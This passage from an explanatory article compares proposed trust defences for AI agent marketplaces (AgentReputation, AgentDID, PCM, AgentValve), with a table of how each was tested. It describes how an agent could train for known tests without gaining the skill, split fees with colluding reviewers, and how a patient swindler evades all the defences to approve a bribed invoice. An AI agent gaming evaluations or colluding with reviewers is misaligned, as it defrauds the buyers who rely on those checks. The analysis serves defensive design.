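In an example used to explain AgentReputation, two agents compete to audit a program that controls $10 million. One has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but only ten security jobs, which automated scanners checked. The other has completed 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. AgentReputation ignores the debugging jobs and ranks the second agent higher. It can also require a larger deposit from an agent with a limited record, which is similar to the staked warrants that improved honesty among language-model sellers.

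AgentReputation is a conceptual framework that nobody has tested. Its reasoning is sound and would stop a swindler from using a record of 500 currency conversions to win an invoicing contract, but this example shows only how the rules are supposed to work. The designers haven't settled how to measure how thorough a check is, and the rest of the framework depends on that measure.

Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still train for known tests without gaining the skill, or share its fee with a reviewer who approves bad work. They suggest creating new tests for each evaluation and assigning reviewers at random. Random assignment helps only if most reviewers are honest, so an open market would face the Sybil problem again, this time among reviewers. How to treat newcomers is also an open question.

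### How the tests compare

| Defence | Attacks in the test | Does the attacker adapt? | What the attack costs | Effect on honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDID | None | No | $0.88 or less per identity | Not measured |
| PCM | 712 prepared lies | No, the list is fixed | An old success to cite | Some true claims fail because of their form |
| AgentValve | Up to 10,000 fakes, and malicious buyers | Partly, by choosing damaging routes | An entry fee equal to the trust it buys | 50 of 100 payments blocked in the Ethereum network |
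| AgentReputation | None | No | Not measured | Not measured |

AgentValve has the most thorough test of the four. Its theorem covers any strategy within the stated assumptions, and its designers looked for the worst routes an attacker could choose and published figures that make the system look hard to use. PCM was tested against the widest range of attacks, but they came from a fixed list and couldn't adapt to the defence. The test of the complaint-based penalty in the experimental markets was more demanding in one respect, because some sellers had orders to stay just under the penalty's threshold.

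Nobody outside the design teams appears to have repeated any of these tests. Repeating PCM's would be fairly easy because its benchmark is public. An outsider could write 100 new lies after reading the rules and see how many get through. For AgentDID, the obvious first test is LevelBlue's attack, and the next is forwarding the readiness probe to another agent.

The results also can't be combined into a single success rate, because the defences stop different things. Using all of them would leave fewer ways to cheat, but a patient swindler could still get past them without forging anything. He registers under his own name, earns a real credential for finding errors in invoices and passes the trial task. His PCM records are accurate, because his agent did write the report attributed to it. He pays AgentValve's fee and does honest work for six months, and the furniture maker's positive feedback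 raises his limit.

A supplier then bribes the swindler to approve an invoice inflated by $2,000. PCM has no type of claim for "this invoice is correct", so it has no false claim to reject. AgentValve limits what the furniture maker can pay the swindler, which is only $20. The extra $2,000 goes to the supplier as an ordinary payment for furniture parts, which AgentValve doesn't control.
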